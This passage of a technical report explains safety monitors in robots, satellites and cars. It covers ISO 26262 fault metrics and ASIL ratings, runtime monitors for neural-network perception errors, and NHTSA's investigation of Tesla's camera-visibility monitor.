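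The designers suggest choosing the mode by task. Avoiding a collision in orbit needs redundancy, but spotting clouds in photographs can tolerate an occasional error. A satellite operator could also consider the radiation level. The paper cites estimates from about 5 flipped bits per 10 billion per day in low orbit to one in a hundred per day in a higher orbit during an extreme solar event. The choice is harder for the robot, because its only camera network affects safety whenever it moves, and solar storms don't give it a reason to switch modes. Its speed would be a reasonable basis for switching, because a parked robot can do little harm. Its battery level would be easier to use but doesn't show how much harm a wrong result could do.

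### Heat and low batteries

When a chip gets too hot, it usually lowers its clock speed to cool down (throttling), so every task takes longer. The robot's normal workload of 90 milliseconds fits into the cycle only if the processor runs at 90% of full speed or more. At 80%, the same work takes 112.5 milliseconds, so the computer is overloaded even on an empty street. A difficult image would take the full 100 milliseconds for perception alone and leave no time for the monitor, whatever its rank.

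In *Mixed Criticality Scheduling upon Varying Speed Processors* (2013), Baruah and Guo studied processors whose speed can drop. They argue that this matters more as makers of safety-critical products turn to ordinary commercial chips, which are designed for good average performance, not predictable timing. Their model has a normal speed and a degraded one, and only high-criticality tasks run at the degraded speed. This is sensible for a brief slowdown, but heat may keep a robot's processor slow for a whole summer afternoon, and a low-criticality monitor would then be off for hours.

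Battery-saving schemes can have the same effect. Burns and Davis describe one that gives each program a power budget. If a critical program exceeds its budget, the scheme takes the excess from the budget of the next most critical program. Another scheme cuts energy use by 17% but lets low-criticality tasks miss up to 4% of their deadlines. If the monitor is one of those tasks, some of that saving comes from skipped checks.

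Switching off the monitor would gain the robot little. Suppose its motors draw 30 watts and its computer draws 10, of which the monitor accounts for 2. With 10 watt-hours left in the battery, the robot can travel 1,350 metres with the monitor on and about 1,420 with it off. Planning to return to the shop 70 metres earlier would achieve the same thing. A phone or wearable has no motors, so the monitor's share of the energy could be much larger.

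Low power and heat can also make hardware faults more likely. Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPID-DNN* that tight power limits lead designers to lower a chip's voltage and leave out hardware protection, although low voltage and heat both make bit errors more common. A monitor for such errors may therefore be most useful just when a battery-saving mode would switch it off. *RAPID-DNN* instead divides a network between two different accelerators, based on which layers are most sensitive to errors. In simulations, this improved accuracy under faults by an average of 9.8 percentage points and added 2.4% to delay and 3.3% to energy use. The method doesn't detect faults, however, and it needs a product with at least two accelerators.

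### Slowing the product instead of dropping its monitor

One scheme in Burns and Davis's survey handles overload by raising the processor's speed when a critical task overruns, so that the other tasks can still finish. This uses more energy and produces more heat, so it is little help to a robot that is already hot or nearly out of power.

The robot could also slow from 1.5 to 1.25 metres per second. It could then take 120 milliseconds per cycle, which is enough to run all three tasks even in the worst case, and still move only 15 centimetres between checks. Its braking distance would shrink by about 30%. If the processor were throttled to 80%, the worst case would take 150 milliseconds, and the robot would have to slow to 1 metre per second.

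A one-kilometre delivery takes about 11 minutes at full speed and 13 at 1.25 metres per second. If the robot slows down for only 5% of the way, the customer waits about seven seconds longer. That seems a small delay in exchange for keeping both the monitor and the voice interface. However, other people don't slow down with the robot, so a cyclist approaching at 5 metres per second covers an extra 10 centimetres during the longer cycle.

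Stopping is simpler but not always safe, for example when a car is in the fast lane of a motorway. Products that can't stop at once need either enough reserve to keep the monitor running until they reach a safe place, or a separate safety chip so that the monitor doesn't compete for the main processor. A phone's chatbot can do the equivalent of slowing down by making the user wait until the guard model has checked the answer, which is annoying but harmless.

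Customers complain about delays but not about skipped checks, so a maker who relies on complaints will be inclined to drop the monitor rather than slow the system down, even when the delay would be only a few seconds.

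## Diagnostic coverage and how the car standard ISO 26262 allocates it

ISO 26262 links each hazard to a required amount of fault detection, so a carmaker that follows the standard cannot drop a monitor simply because no customer would notice. Without the monitor, the car's calculated failure rate may be far above the limit. The calculation does not include the monitor's price, but it starts from three ratings that engineers have to estimate, and a company that wants to save money can estimate each one leniently.

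ISO adapted the method for road vehicles from IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems. IEC 61508 bases its safety grade on the failure rate of components, while an ASIL depends only on the hazard, so a carmaker can't get a more lenient ASIL by fitting more reliable parts. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US transport department, lists this change as a strength.

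### From a hazard to an ASIL

In electric power steering, a motor helps the driver turn the wheel. The motor might turn the wheel without a command, or its help might suddenly stop. Engineers combine each malfunction with the situations in which it could happen, such as a bend at high speed. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), written for NHTSA, counts 26 such situations for power steering and 201 for brakes.

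The engineers then rate each combination for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). The table gives shortened definitions from the standard's first edition, as presented in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017).

| Rating | Severity | Exposure, for most drivers | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
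| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year | At least 99% of people can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

A lookup table in the standard turns the three ratings into an ASIL, and adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM. A hazard rated zero on any of the three needs no ASIL.

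If the motor pulls a fast car out of its lane, people may die (S3), the situation arises on almost every drive (E4), and many drivers could not correct a strong pull in time (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. Brewer and colleagues also rated unintended steering D. They rated a sudden loss of assistance only B, after which the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort.

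Engineers give each hazard the ASIL of its worst situation. They then write a safety goal, such as preventing unintended steering, and the hardware has to meet the targets for that goal's ASIL. The engineers can also split a strict requirement between two independent parts.

### The three hardware targets

The targets concern random hardware faults. A single-point fault is dangerous by itself and occurs in a part that no monitor checks. A residual fault is a dangerous fault that a monitor misses in a part it does check. A latent fault does no harm by itself and goes unnoticed, but it can become dangerous when a second fault occurs. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* gives the example of a broken detection circuit.

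Each kind of fault has a rate, written λ. The single-point fault metric is the share of the total fault rate that is not immediately dangerous:

1 − Σ(λ single-point + λ residual) / Σλ

The latent-fault metric is the share of the remaining faults that won't stay hidden:

1 − Σλ latent / Σ(λ − λ single-point − λ residual)

Both metrics count only safety-related hardware. The third target is an absolute limit on the rate of dangerous hardware failures, which the standard abbreviates to PMHF. Gravagnone (2025), in *Functional Safety Analysis and Embedded Safety Mechanisms Implementation*, a thesis on a car part graded ASIL C, approximates this rate as

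Σ(λ single-point + λ residual) + Σ(λ detected × λ latent × lifetime)

The second sum covers pairs of faults, in which the monitor breaks first and the part it should have checked breaks later.

| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Rate of dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No target | No target | No target |
| B | At least 90% (recommended) | At least 60% (recommended) | Under 100 FIT (recommended) |
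| C | At least 97% | At least 80% (recommended) | Under 100 FIT |
| D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Under 10 FIT |

The values come from Gravagnone. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016) confirms that the limit on the failure rate is compulsory only at ASIL C and D. A maker may use another method instead of calculating that rate, as Infineon notes, but still has to evaluate the two ratios.

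A monitor that protects only an ASIL A function therefore isn't needed to meet any numerical target. At ASIL B, a maker can miss all three targets without breaking a firm requirement, but it would have to explain why it missed them.

### What 500 FIT looks like with and without a monitor

Diagnostic coverage is the share of an element's dangerous fault rate that a monitor detects or controls. An annex to ISO 26262 sorts monitors into three classes by the coverage they can typically achieve. Gravagnone explains why some monitors achieve higher coverage than others.

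| Class | Coverage | Typical monitor | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | Watchdog that sets only a latest time for the processor's reply | A program that skips steps and replies too early |
| Medium | 90% | Watchdog that also sets an earliest time | A program that replies on time with a wrong result |
| High | 99% | Two processor cores in lockstep | A fault that affects both cores in the same way |

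ISO (2011) labels the annex "informative" in its published contents list, so these figures are guidance. A maker still has to justify the coverage it claims for its own design.

Suppose the steering processor has 500 FIT of dangerous faults and, for simplicity, no other faults. The remaining dangerous fault rate is then 500 × (1 − coverage) FIT. The last column applies this rate to a million cars that each run for 9,500 hours, a typical useful life according to In Compliance Magazine.

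| Monitor | Coverage | Dangerous faults left | Strictest ASIL whose targets it meets | Dangerous failures in a million cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | 99% | 5 FIT | D | About 48 |
| Watchdog with earliest and latest time | 90% | 50 FIT | B | 475 |
| Watchdog with latest time only | 60% | 200 FIT | A, which has no targets | 1,900 |
| None | 0% | 500 FIT | A, which has no targets | 4,750 |

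With 90% coverage, the remaining 50 FIT would be low enough for ASIL C, but the single-point fault metric is also 90%, and ASIL C requires 97%.

If the maker removed the lockstep comparison, the dangerous failure rate would rise from 5 to 500 FIT, which is 50 times the limit for ASIL D. The safety case (the documented argument that the car is safe enough) would no longer hold. The maker would have to add another monitor, redesign the steering or argue for a lower ASIL.

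A processor with only 8 FIT of dangerous faults would meet the rate limit without a monitor, but its single-point fault metric would be zero, so it would still fall short. This metric is probably the standard's best protection against dropping monitors, because it stops a maker from relying on good parts alone.

The protection is weaker for small parts. The targets apply to the whole steering system, so a maker may be able to leave a 2 FIT part unmonitored if the other parts use little of the allowance. The processor's 5 FIT also leaves less margin than it seems to, because it takes half of the 10 FIT available to the entire system.

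A monitor also has to act in time. Gravagnone explains that the time to detect a fault plus the time to react must be shorter than the time the fault takes to cause a hazardous event. If a faulty motor needs 300 milliseconds to pull the car out of its lane, a check every 50 milliseconds followed by a 100-millisecond shutdown is fast enough. If an overloaded computer ran the check only every 250 milliseconds, detection and shutdown could take 350 milliseconds. The monitor would still find the same faults, but it might react too late to prevent the hazard.

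### Checking that the monitor still works

A monitor can break without anyone noticing, because a car with a broken monitor drives normally until something else fails. *Applying ISO 26262 to Power Management in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) describes a circuit that compares a chip's supply voltage with a limit. If the circuit's output sticks at "no fault", it will miss the next fault. Many chips therefore test this circuit when the car starts. They briefly push its input past the limit and check that the alarm comes on.

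The magazine's earlier article describes a similar arrangement for power steering. A monitor compares the motor's intended and actual current, and cuts the power through a relay if they differ too much. The article estimates 28 FIT of dangerous faults in the motor's drive circuit and 90% coverage for the monitor, which leaves 2.8 FIT undetected. The monitor can't cut the power if the relay fails to open, so the car tests the relay at every start. A relay that breaks during a journey can still go unnoticed until the next start, on average about an hour later.

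The limit on dangerous failures does little to enforce such tests. Let the monitor of the 500 FIT processor have 100 FIT of its own faults that silently disable it, and let nobody ever test it. By the end of their 9,500 hours, about 950 of a million cars would be driving with a dead monitor. In Gravagnone's formula, these double faults add

495 FIT × 100 FIT × 9,500 hours ≈ 0.5 FIT

The total rises from 5 to about 5.5 FIT, still well within the limit for ASIL D. But the latent-fault metric is 1 − 100/595, or 83%, below the 90% that ASIL D requires. A start-up test that finds nine in ten of the monitor's faults would raise the metric to 98%.

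To meet the latent-fault metric, the maker of an ASIL D system must therefore check the monitor itself, even though the calculated risk from a failed monitor is small. That seems a sensible precaution, because the calculation assumes that the monitor and the processor fail independently, but a shared power supply could disable both at once.

The metric counts only random hardware faults, so it does not change if an engineer disables the monitor in a software update. A start-up test that runs the whole monitor might reveal that it is disabled, unless the same update removes the test.

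### The driver as a reason for a lower grade

Khastgir and colleagues write that the car industry always pushes for lower ASILs to keep development costs down. In *Agonising Over ASILs*, Ellims and Monkhouse (2012) argue that severity depends mostly on physics and exposure on how people drive, so controllability is the main way to influence the risk, and therefore the ASIL. They worked for a company that makes in-wheel electric motors for cars, so they had to rate hazards themselves.

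For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, claiming that at least 90% of drivers can cope lowers the ASIL from D to C, and claiming 99% lowers it to B. ISO 26262 would then recommend, rather than require, a monitor with only 90% coverage for the steering processor.

Using ASIL C instead of ASIL D is reasonable if 90% of drivers can cope with a failure, as the company claims. ASIL C allows up to 100 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours, and if one driver in ten can't cope, up to 10 of them cause harm. ASIL D allows up to 10, so the limit on harm is the same even if no driver can cope. But if only half of drivers can cope, up to 50 failures per billion hours cause harm under ASIL C, compared with up to 5 under ASIL D.

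A company can test such a claim. Ellims and Monkhouse injected motor faults into a moving car 89 times. In the example they show, the driver began to correct the steering after about 0.2 seconds and finished by about 0.5 seconds. Drivers respond to a sideways pull almost by reflex, much as they do to a gust of wind. Their reactions are less dependable in emergency braking, for which Ellims and Monkhouse cite reaction times from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds. Evidence that drivers can handle one kind of failure may therefore be a poor guide to whether they can handle another.

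Assistance systems make the driver's reaction harder to predict. Brewer and colleagues examined five hazards of a system that steers to keep the car in its lane. Four of the five, including an unexpected shutdown, were ASIL B with an attentive driver, but all five were ASIL D with an inattentive one. They treated inattention as foreseeable misuse, citing simulator studies in which drivers braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later after less than an hour of automated driving. Tesla reportedly relied on an attentive driver when it left out its second steering unit.

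When self-driving equipment replaces a driver, the rest of the car may still rely on the assumption that a driver will step in. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) considers a company that adds self-driving equipment to an ordinary car. The designers of the brakes may have assumed that a driver would press harder if the power assistance failed. The self-driving equipment now has to apply that extra force, but its maker may not have access to the analysis that contains the assumption.

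ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on rating controllability in a car without a driver. Brewer and colleagues chose the strictest rating, C3. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the car's ability to reach a safe state in time. The rating would compare the intended ability with the ability shown in tests, because a car designed to pull over can't do so if the hard shoulder is blocked. This would make it harder to claim a backup that doesn't work in practice, but the standards bodies have not yet made it a requirement.

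### Exposure and the disagreement among experts

Engineers can also lower the grade through the exposure rating, by dividing a common situation into rare ones. Ellims and Monkhouse warn of this as "salami slicing". A steering fault that is deadly and uncontrollable on any fast road gets ASIL D, because people use fast roads on almost every drive. If the engineers rate fast roads in heavy rain, fog and snow separately, each situation may arise only a few times a year and get ASIL B. The rule that the worst situation decides the grade does not prevent this if every situation is rare.

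Some slicing of driving situations is legitimate. Ellims and Monkhouse point out that cyclists rarely appear on motorways, so a low exposure rating for meeting one there is fair. An assessor has to decide how finely the situations can reasonably be divided.

Experts can disagree widely about a hazard's grade even when they aren't trying to save money. Khastgir and colleagues asked three groups of four people with experience of car safety assessments to grade hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. For the pod hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, one group chose ASIL A, one B and one C. After some members changed groups, two groups chose C and the third chose QM. A monitor that one group would have made compulsory would therefore have been optional for another.

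The researchers then handed out detailed rules for rating severity and controllability. In the last round, all three groups rated unintended braking ASIL A, but they still disagreed about the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The workshop was small, and a pod without a steering wheel is an awkward case for a rating based on drivers. Still, these experts disagreed even though they gained nothing from choosing a low grade. In a company where a low grade saves money, engineers could honestly choose the lowest of several defensible grades.

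### Failure rates, coverage claims and number games

Once the engineers have set the ASIL, the result depends on the failure rates and the coverage they enter. Data on component failures vary widely, according to In Compliance Magazine. Gravagnone describes how a manufacturer can choose a cautious failure rate or a lower one that holds only within the product's expected lifetime.

The rate of dangerous faults left undetected also depends on the share of faults that engineers count as harmless. By default, Texas Instruments treats half of the momentary faults in digital logic and some memory as safe, but none of the permanent ones. For a processor with 1,000 FIT of momentary faults, this assumption gives the 500 FIT of dangerous faults in the example. If only 20% were harmless, 800 FIT would be dangerous, and a monitor that catches 99% of them would leave 8 FIT instead of 5. The default is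 not necessarily optimistic, since more than 90% of faults did not change the result in the unprotected satellite chip that Tedeschi and colleagues simulated.

Small errors in estimating coverage have a larger effect on the rate of undetected failures. If a monitor rated at 99% coverage catches only 98% of dangerous failures, the undetected rate doubles from 5 to 10 FIT and the processor no longer meets ASIL D. The trade magazine New Electronics describes manual analysis of coverage as error-prone and warns that the results of fault simulations depend on the chosen inputs. Physical tests can also contradict a designer's expectations, as they did in the Camry whose watchdog caught the failure of only one task in 24.

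Outsiders can rarely check these figures because, according to Gravagnone, chipmakers usually share their detailed fault analysis only under confidentiality agreements. Gravagnone had to leave much of the work on the ASIL C part out of the thesis for that reason.

Critics also object that a maker can improve the ratios without making the car safer. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* notes that the single-point fault metric resembles the safe failure fraction, a ratio in IEC 61508. Both improve when harmless faults become more common. In the example, a monitor with 90% coverage left 50 FIT of dangerous faults out of 500, too many for ASIL C. If the maker adds safety-related circuits with 1,200 FIT of harmless faults, the metric rises to 1 − 50/1,700, or 97.1%, and the system passes with the same 50 FIT of dangerous faults.

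The absolute failure rate stays at 50 FIT however many harmless circuits the maker adds, so this trick can never get the system to ASIL D. It can still work for ASIL C, where the limit is 100 FIT. The maker can't count the radio, because only safety-related hardware enters the ratio. Extra circuits also cost money, so a maker is more likely to gain by estimating generously how many faults in its existing circuits are harmless.

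*In Compliance Magazine* defends the calculation more modestly, as "merely a structured record of the analyst's best understanding" and not a proof of safety. The record is still useful, because an engineer who wants to remove a monitor has to change a number that a colleague may question. Ellims and Monkhouse, however, think the industry focuses too much on ASILs, since a correct grade is irrelevant if the engineers have chosen the wrong safety goal.

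### Legal standing and scope

ISO 26262 is a voluntary industry standard, and NHTSA's research programme treats it as one. Brewer and colleagues list possible minimum safety requirements for vehicle electronics as a separate research subject. But according to Gravagnone, manufacturers in many markets use the standard to show that they comply with safety regulations. A carmaker that ignored it would need another way to convince regulators.

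The standard covers mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. A delivery robot that travels on pavements would probably fall outside it, although its maker could follow IEC 61508 instead.

ISO is preparing a new edition of the standard and, on 14 October 2026, opened a 12-week vote on a draft of Part 5, which contains the hardware targets (ISO, 2026). UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the earliest publication date and listed artificial intelligence among the topics for the update. Products already on sale or under development when the new edition appears will be exempt from it. The draft of Part 5 still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, so functional insufficiencies would not count against any of the three targets.

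## Monitoring a neural network's own mistakes

The hardware targets of ISO 26262 don't cover a network's wrong outputs, and including them would be hard because a maker has to know roughly how often a part fails, and in what ways, to calculate diagnostic coverage. There is no agreed figure for how often a camera network misses a pedestrian.

### Two processors that agree on a wrong answer

When a neural network misses a person, two cores running it in lockstep produce the same wrong output, so comparing them reveals no error. These misses don't lower the cores' diagnostic coverage, which counts only hardware faults. Suppose the delivery robot's cores have 500 FIT of dangerous faults and 99% coverage, like the steering processor in the earlier example, so 5 FIT go undetected. If the camera network also misses a person in the robot's path once every 10,000 hours, that adds 100,000 FIT. Lockstep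 then cuts the total only from 100,500 to 100,005 FIT, or by about 0.5%.

That figure is correct for broken hardware. A buyer who took it for the share of all dangerous errors would be badly misled.

Compressing a network can cause errors that lockstep also misses, because both cores do the same rounded arithmetic. Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, tested several image-sorting networks and found that errors from lower numerical precision are rare and hard to predict, but significant. Comparing the compressed network with the original would expose these errors, but makers usually compress a network because the original doesn't fit on the device.

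### Why coverage changes from street to street

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the pedestrians that the robot's network misses in fog, but only 20% of those it misses because they wear dark clothes. In a foggy port, where fog causes 80% of the misses and dark clothes cause the rest, the monitor catches 80% of them. In a dry inland town, where fog causes only 10%, the same monitor catches about 28%. The maker therefore can't print a single coverage figure on the monitor's data sheet that holds in both places.

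The rate of misses is just as hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the network dangerously misses people less than once in 10 million hours (100 FIT, the limit for ASIL C), the maker would need about 30 million hours without one such miss. A fleet of 10,000 robots would take a year to cover that, and someone would have to check the recordings, because a network that fails to detect a person doesn't log the miss. The count would restart with each new version of the network.

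Engineers can test a monitor for hardware faults by flipping bits at random and counting how many of those faults it catches. Testing a monitor for a neural network's mistakes is harder because no one can list everything a street can contain. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues argue in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that generating representative test inputs is as difficult as training a network that never fails on new inputs.

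A monitor may also share the network's blind spots. If the maker trains both on the same daytime photographs, both may fail on the same dark coat. The coverage calculation for hardware assumes that the monitor and the part it checks fail independently, and that assumption is much weaker here.

### How monitors look for mistakes

Schotschneider and colleagues sort monitors by whether they watch a network's inputs, its internal activity or its outputs.

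Input monitors check for unfamiliar images. One method trains a second network to compress and rebuild familiar images. It rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers an alarm. These monitors catch obvious anomalies but are less reliable with subtler ones, such as rare weather. They may also trigger an alarm for a newly painted purple shop front but not when the network misses an ordinary-looking pedestrian.

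Internal monitors compare the network's activity with its activity during training. A simple version checks each artificial neuron against its range on training images, as TERMon does for its eight numbers. More elaborate versions look for signs of a missed object. In networks that interpret lidar, the early layers are more informative than the last one, which *TRIM* (2026) attributes to their finer spatial detail. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) compared ways of predicting failure on 600 simulated runs of AI models that control robots, and the monitors that used internal activity performed best overall. A maker that buys its network from a supplier may not have access to this activity.

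Output monitors are simpler because they need only the network's output. Many check the network's confidence score, but networks often give high scores to wrong answers. Missed objects are a worse problem because, as *TRIM* points out, they may produce no output at all, and so no confidence score to check.

Plausibility checks use knowledge of how the world behaves to catch a network's mistakes. A person standing two metres from the robot can't disappear between one image and the next, so if the network stops detecting the person, something is wrong. The check works only if the network detected the person at least once.

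All these monitors measure a substitute for the mistake itself, because a developer usually can't define a network's failures precisely. This also affects how developers test them. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest, for example, altering images artificially and checking that the monitor flags them as unfamiliar. A monitor could pass that test and still miss most of the errors that matter on a street.

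### How many mistakes they catch

In a November 2025 survey, Schotschneider and colleagues reviewed other people's methods but ran no experiments, so they report no detection rates. Their main table lists 16 methods published from 2019 to 2024. Half had been tried on handwritten digits or a standard set of tiny photographs, which are very different from images of a wet street. Only one method is listed as detecting missed objects. The team concludes that no single monitor can deal with every risk and recommends combining several.

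*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tests a monitor called FAME, which checks a perception network's detections against formal rules for how they should behave over time. In 100 difficult runs, the network failed its safety requirement 31 times without any internal sign of trouble. FAME caught 29 of those failures, or 93.5%. In one of them, it detected that a nearby pedestrian had vanished from the network's output without leaving the area. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs.

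These are good results from a small test. With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs, according to the paper. At that rate, 10,000 delivery robots making ten deliveries a day each would raise 3,600 false alarms a day, if each delivery counted as a run. The detection rate also counts only warnings, so it doesn't show how many accidents were avoided.

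*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a stricter measure, whether the car finishes its drive safely. In a simulator, a car with perfect information completed all 54 test drives, but a car that relied on a neural network for perception completed only nine. When a module corrected the network's output during the drive, the car completed the same nine drives and 33 of the other 45 (73%). In the remaining 12, the network's errors didn't fit the error model that the researchers had built from data. The module's safety guarantee depends on that fit, so it failed much as neural networks do, in cases its data didn't represent well.

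A monitor's results can also reverse when conditions change. Dario and colleagues studied aircraft landing and tested a monitor designed to recognise when the network itself was likely to be wrong. On normal images, it improved safety about as much as the alternatives and rejected far fewer usable images, but it was less effective on corrupted images. Running several monitors in sequence helped, though each one made the system unavailable more often.

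### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

ISO 21448 deals with these mistakes directly. A carmaker that follows it has to look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, such as a low sun. It must then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive. It must also test the car in known dangerous situations, search for unknown ones, and keep watching for new problems after the sale. The carmaker sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them.

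ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for AI components. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs. The document covers safety requirements for the AI system, the quality of training data, testing, measures during operation and a documented argument that the system is safe enough. A runtime monitor can be part of that argument.

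Neither document sets a minimum detection rate for monitors. A carmaker may choose a figure for its own product but has no equivalent of the 99% that ISO 26262 requires for ASIL D.

This makes a weaker monitor harder to fault. If a carmaker replaced lockstep in the steering processor with a watchdog, coverage would fall from 99% to 90% and the design would clearly miss its target. Suppose the carmaker instead replaced a monitor that catches 60% of missed pedestrians in its tests with one that catches 30% and needs half the memory. It would have to revise its safety argument, and a good assessor might reject the new version. But the assessor would have to argue successfully about what is reasonable, while the memory savings are easy to measure.

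A universal number could also mislead, because the maker of the fog detector could report 80% by testing it only in the foggy port. Requiring detection and false alarm rates for each named condition, such as fog, glare and darkness, might work better. NHTSA has asked Tesla for figures of this kind.

### Tesla's switch to cameras alone

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives the car while a human supervises. In mid-2021 the company began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Radar works through fog and glare that blind a camera, so it can detect a vehicle the cameras missed. It can also report an obstacle that isn't there.

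Elon Musk said the reason was signal quality. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes his post that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio). In private messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's approach, disputes this. It also reports that Musk overruled Tesla engineers who warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

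Neither account gives cost as a motive. A car without radar does need fewer parts, and Tesla reportedly left out a steering unit the same year because chips were scarce. But Tesla also switched off the radar in older cars through a software update, which saved no parts. The update may have saved engineering work, because Tesla no longer had to maintain software for both designs.

Unnecessary braking can also lead regulators to investigate a carmaker. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The closure doesn't establish whether removing the radar was a good idea.

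### What Tesla's visibility monitor missed

When Tesla began removing radar, it developed software to detect when poor visibility had degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver. The software monitors for a functional insufficiency rather than a fault, since a low sun can degrade the view of a working camera. FSD relies only on cameras, so the monitor presumably has to detect the glare from the same degraded images.

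NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto describes as a required step before a possible recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 cars. It lists nine incidents, in which one person died and one was injured, and NHTSA is examining six more that may be related.

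NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's monitor either failed to detect that glare, airborne matter or other common conditions were impairing the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the monitor detected nothing or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 70 mph a car travels about 31 metres every second, so a late warning is of little use to a driver who has stopped paying attention.

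NHTSA has not found the cars defective. It refers to an "alleged defect" and says the data "raise concerns" about both the original monitor and the updated one. Its account of individual crashes is firmer because it draws on crash reports and Tesla's own material.

The nine incidents can't show how often the monitor fails, either. If it warned a driver in time, there may have been no crash to report. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Outsiders therefore know neither the number of dangerous errors nor the share the monitor catches, even though it is in more than three million cars.

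The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the monitor. The timing suggests that the report prompted this work, but NHTSA gives only the dates. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. Tesla has an interest in that conclusion, and its cautious wording doesn't mean that the update would have prevented three crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

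### The July 2026 request for information

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the number of correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct silences for two versions of the monitor, and for each version's trigger thresholds. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training and test data. NHTSA further asked about changes Tesla had made to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more misses. With the answers, NHTSA could judge whether Tesla had accepted worse detection in exchange for a more comfortable ride.

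According to the request, Tesla also weakened the "FSD Degraded" alert in a 2024 update by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. Without the chime, a driver who is looking away can miss the alert. Tesla's reasons aren't public, and NHTSA has asked for them. A shortage of memory or power is an unlikely explanation, because a chime needs almost none of either.

NHTSA wants everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek argues that the document almost certainly shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss, but the document isn't public, and Electrek is guessing from the title.

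Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond fully. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight questions to 23 September, including those about the radar document and false alarms. Answers to the questions about detection counts and the missing chime were still due on 12 August.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or a closed case, and it was not publicly known whether Tesla had answered in full. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

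## Designs in which the product cannot run without its monitor

Uber's test car drove normally with Volvo's emergency braking switched off, and a Tesla without its visibility monitor would presumably still steer itself. Monitors like these are easy to drop because the rest of the product works without them. An engineer can judge how easily a monitor could be dropped by asking what else would stop working, or lose its approval, if someone removed it.

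For the delivery robot, the answer depends on how the maker connects the monitor to the rest of the product.

| Monitor | If someone removes it |
|---|---|
| Program that warns a remote operator about dark images | The robot drives as before |
| Check on which the maker's safety case relies | The robot drives, but the maker can no longer argue that it is safe enough |
| Checker that passes every command to the motors | The robot doesn't move |

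A maker short of memory could delete the dark-image program in an afternoon, but it would have to redesign how the robot moves before it could delete the motor checker.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Under ISO 26262, engineers can use ASIL decomposition to build a safety case that depends on two parts. They replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assign these to independent parts, each of which must be able to achieve the safety goal alone. They may then develop at least one of the parts to a lower grade.

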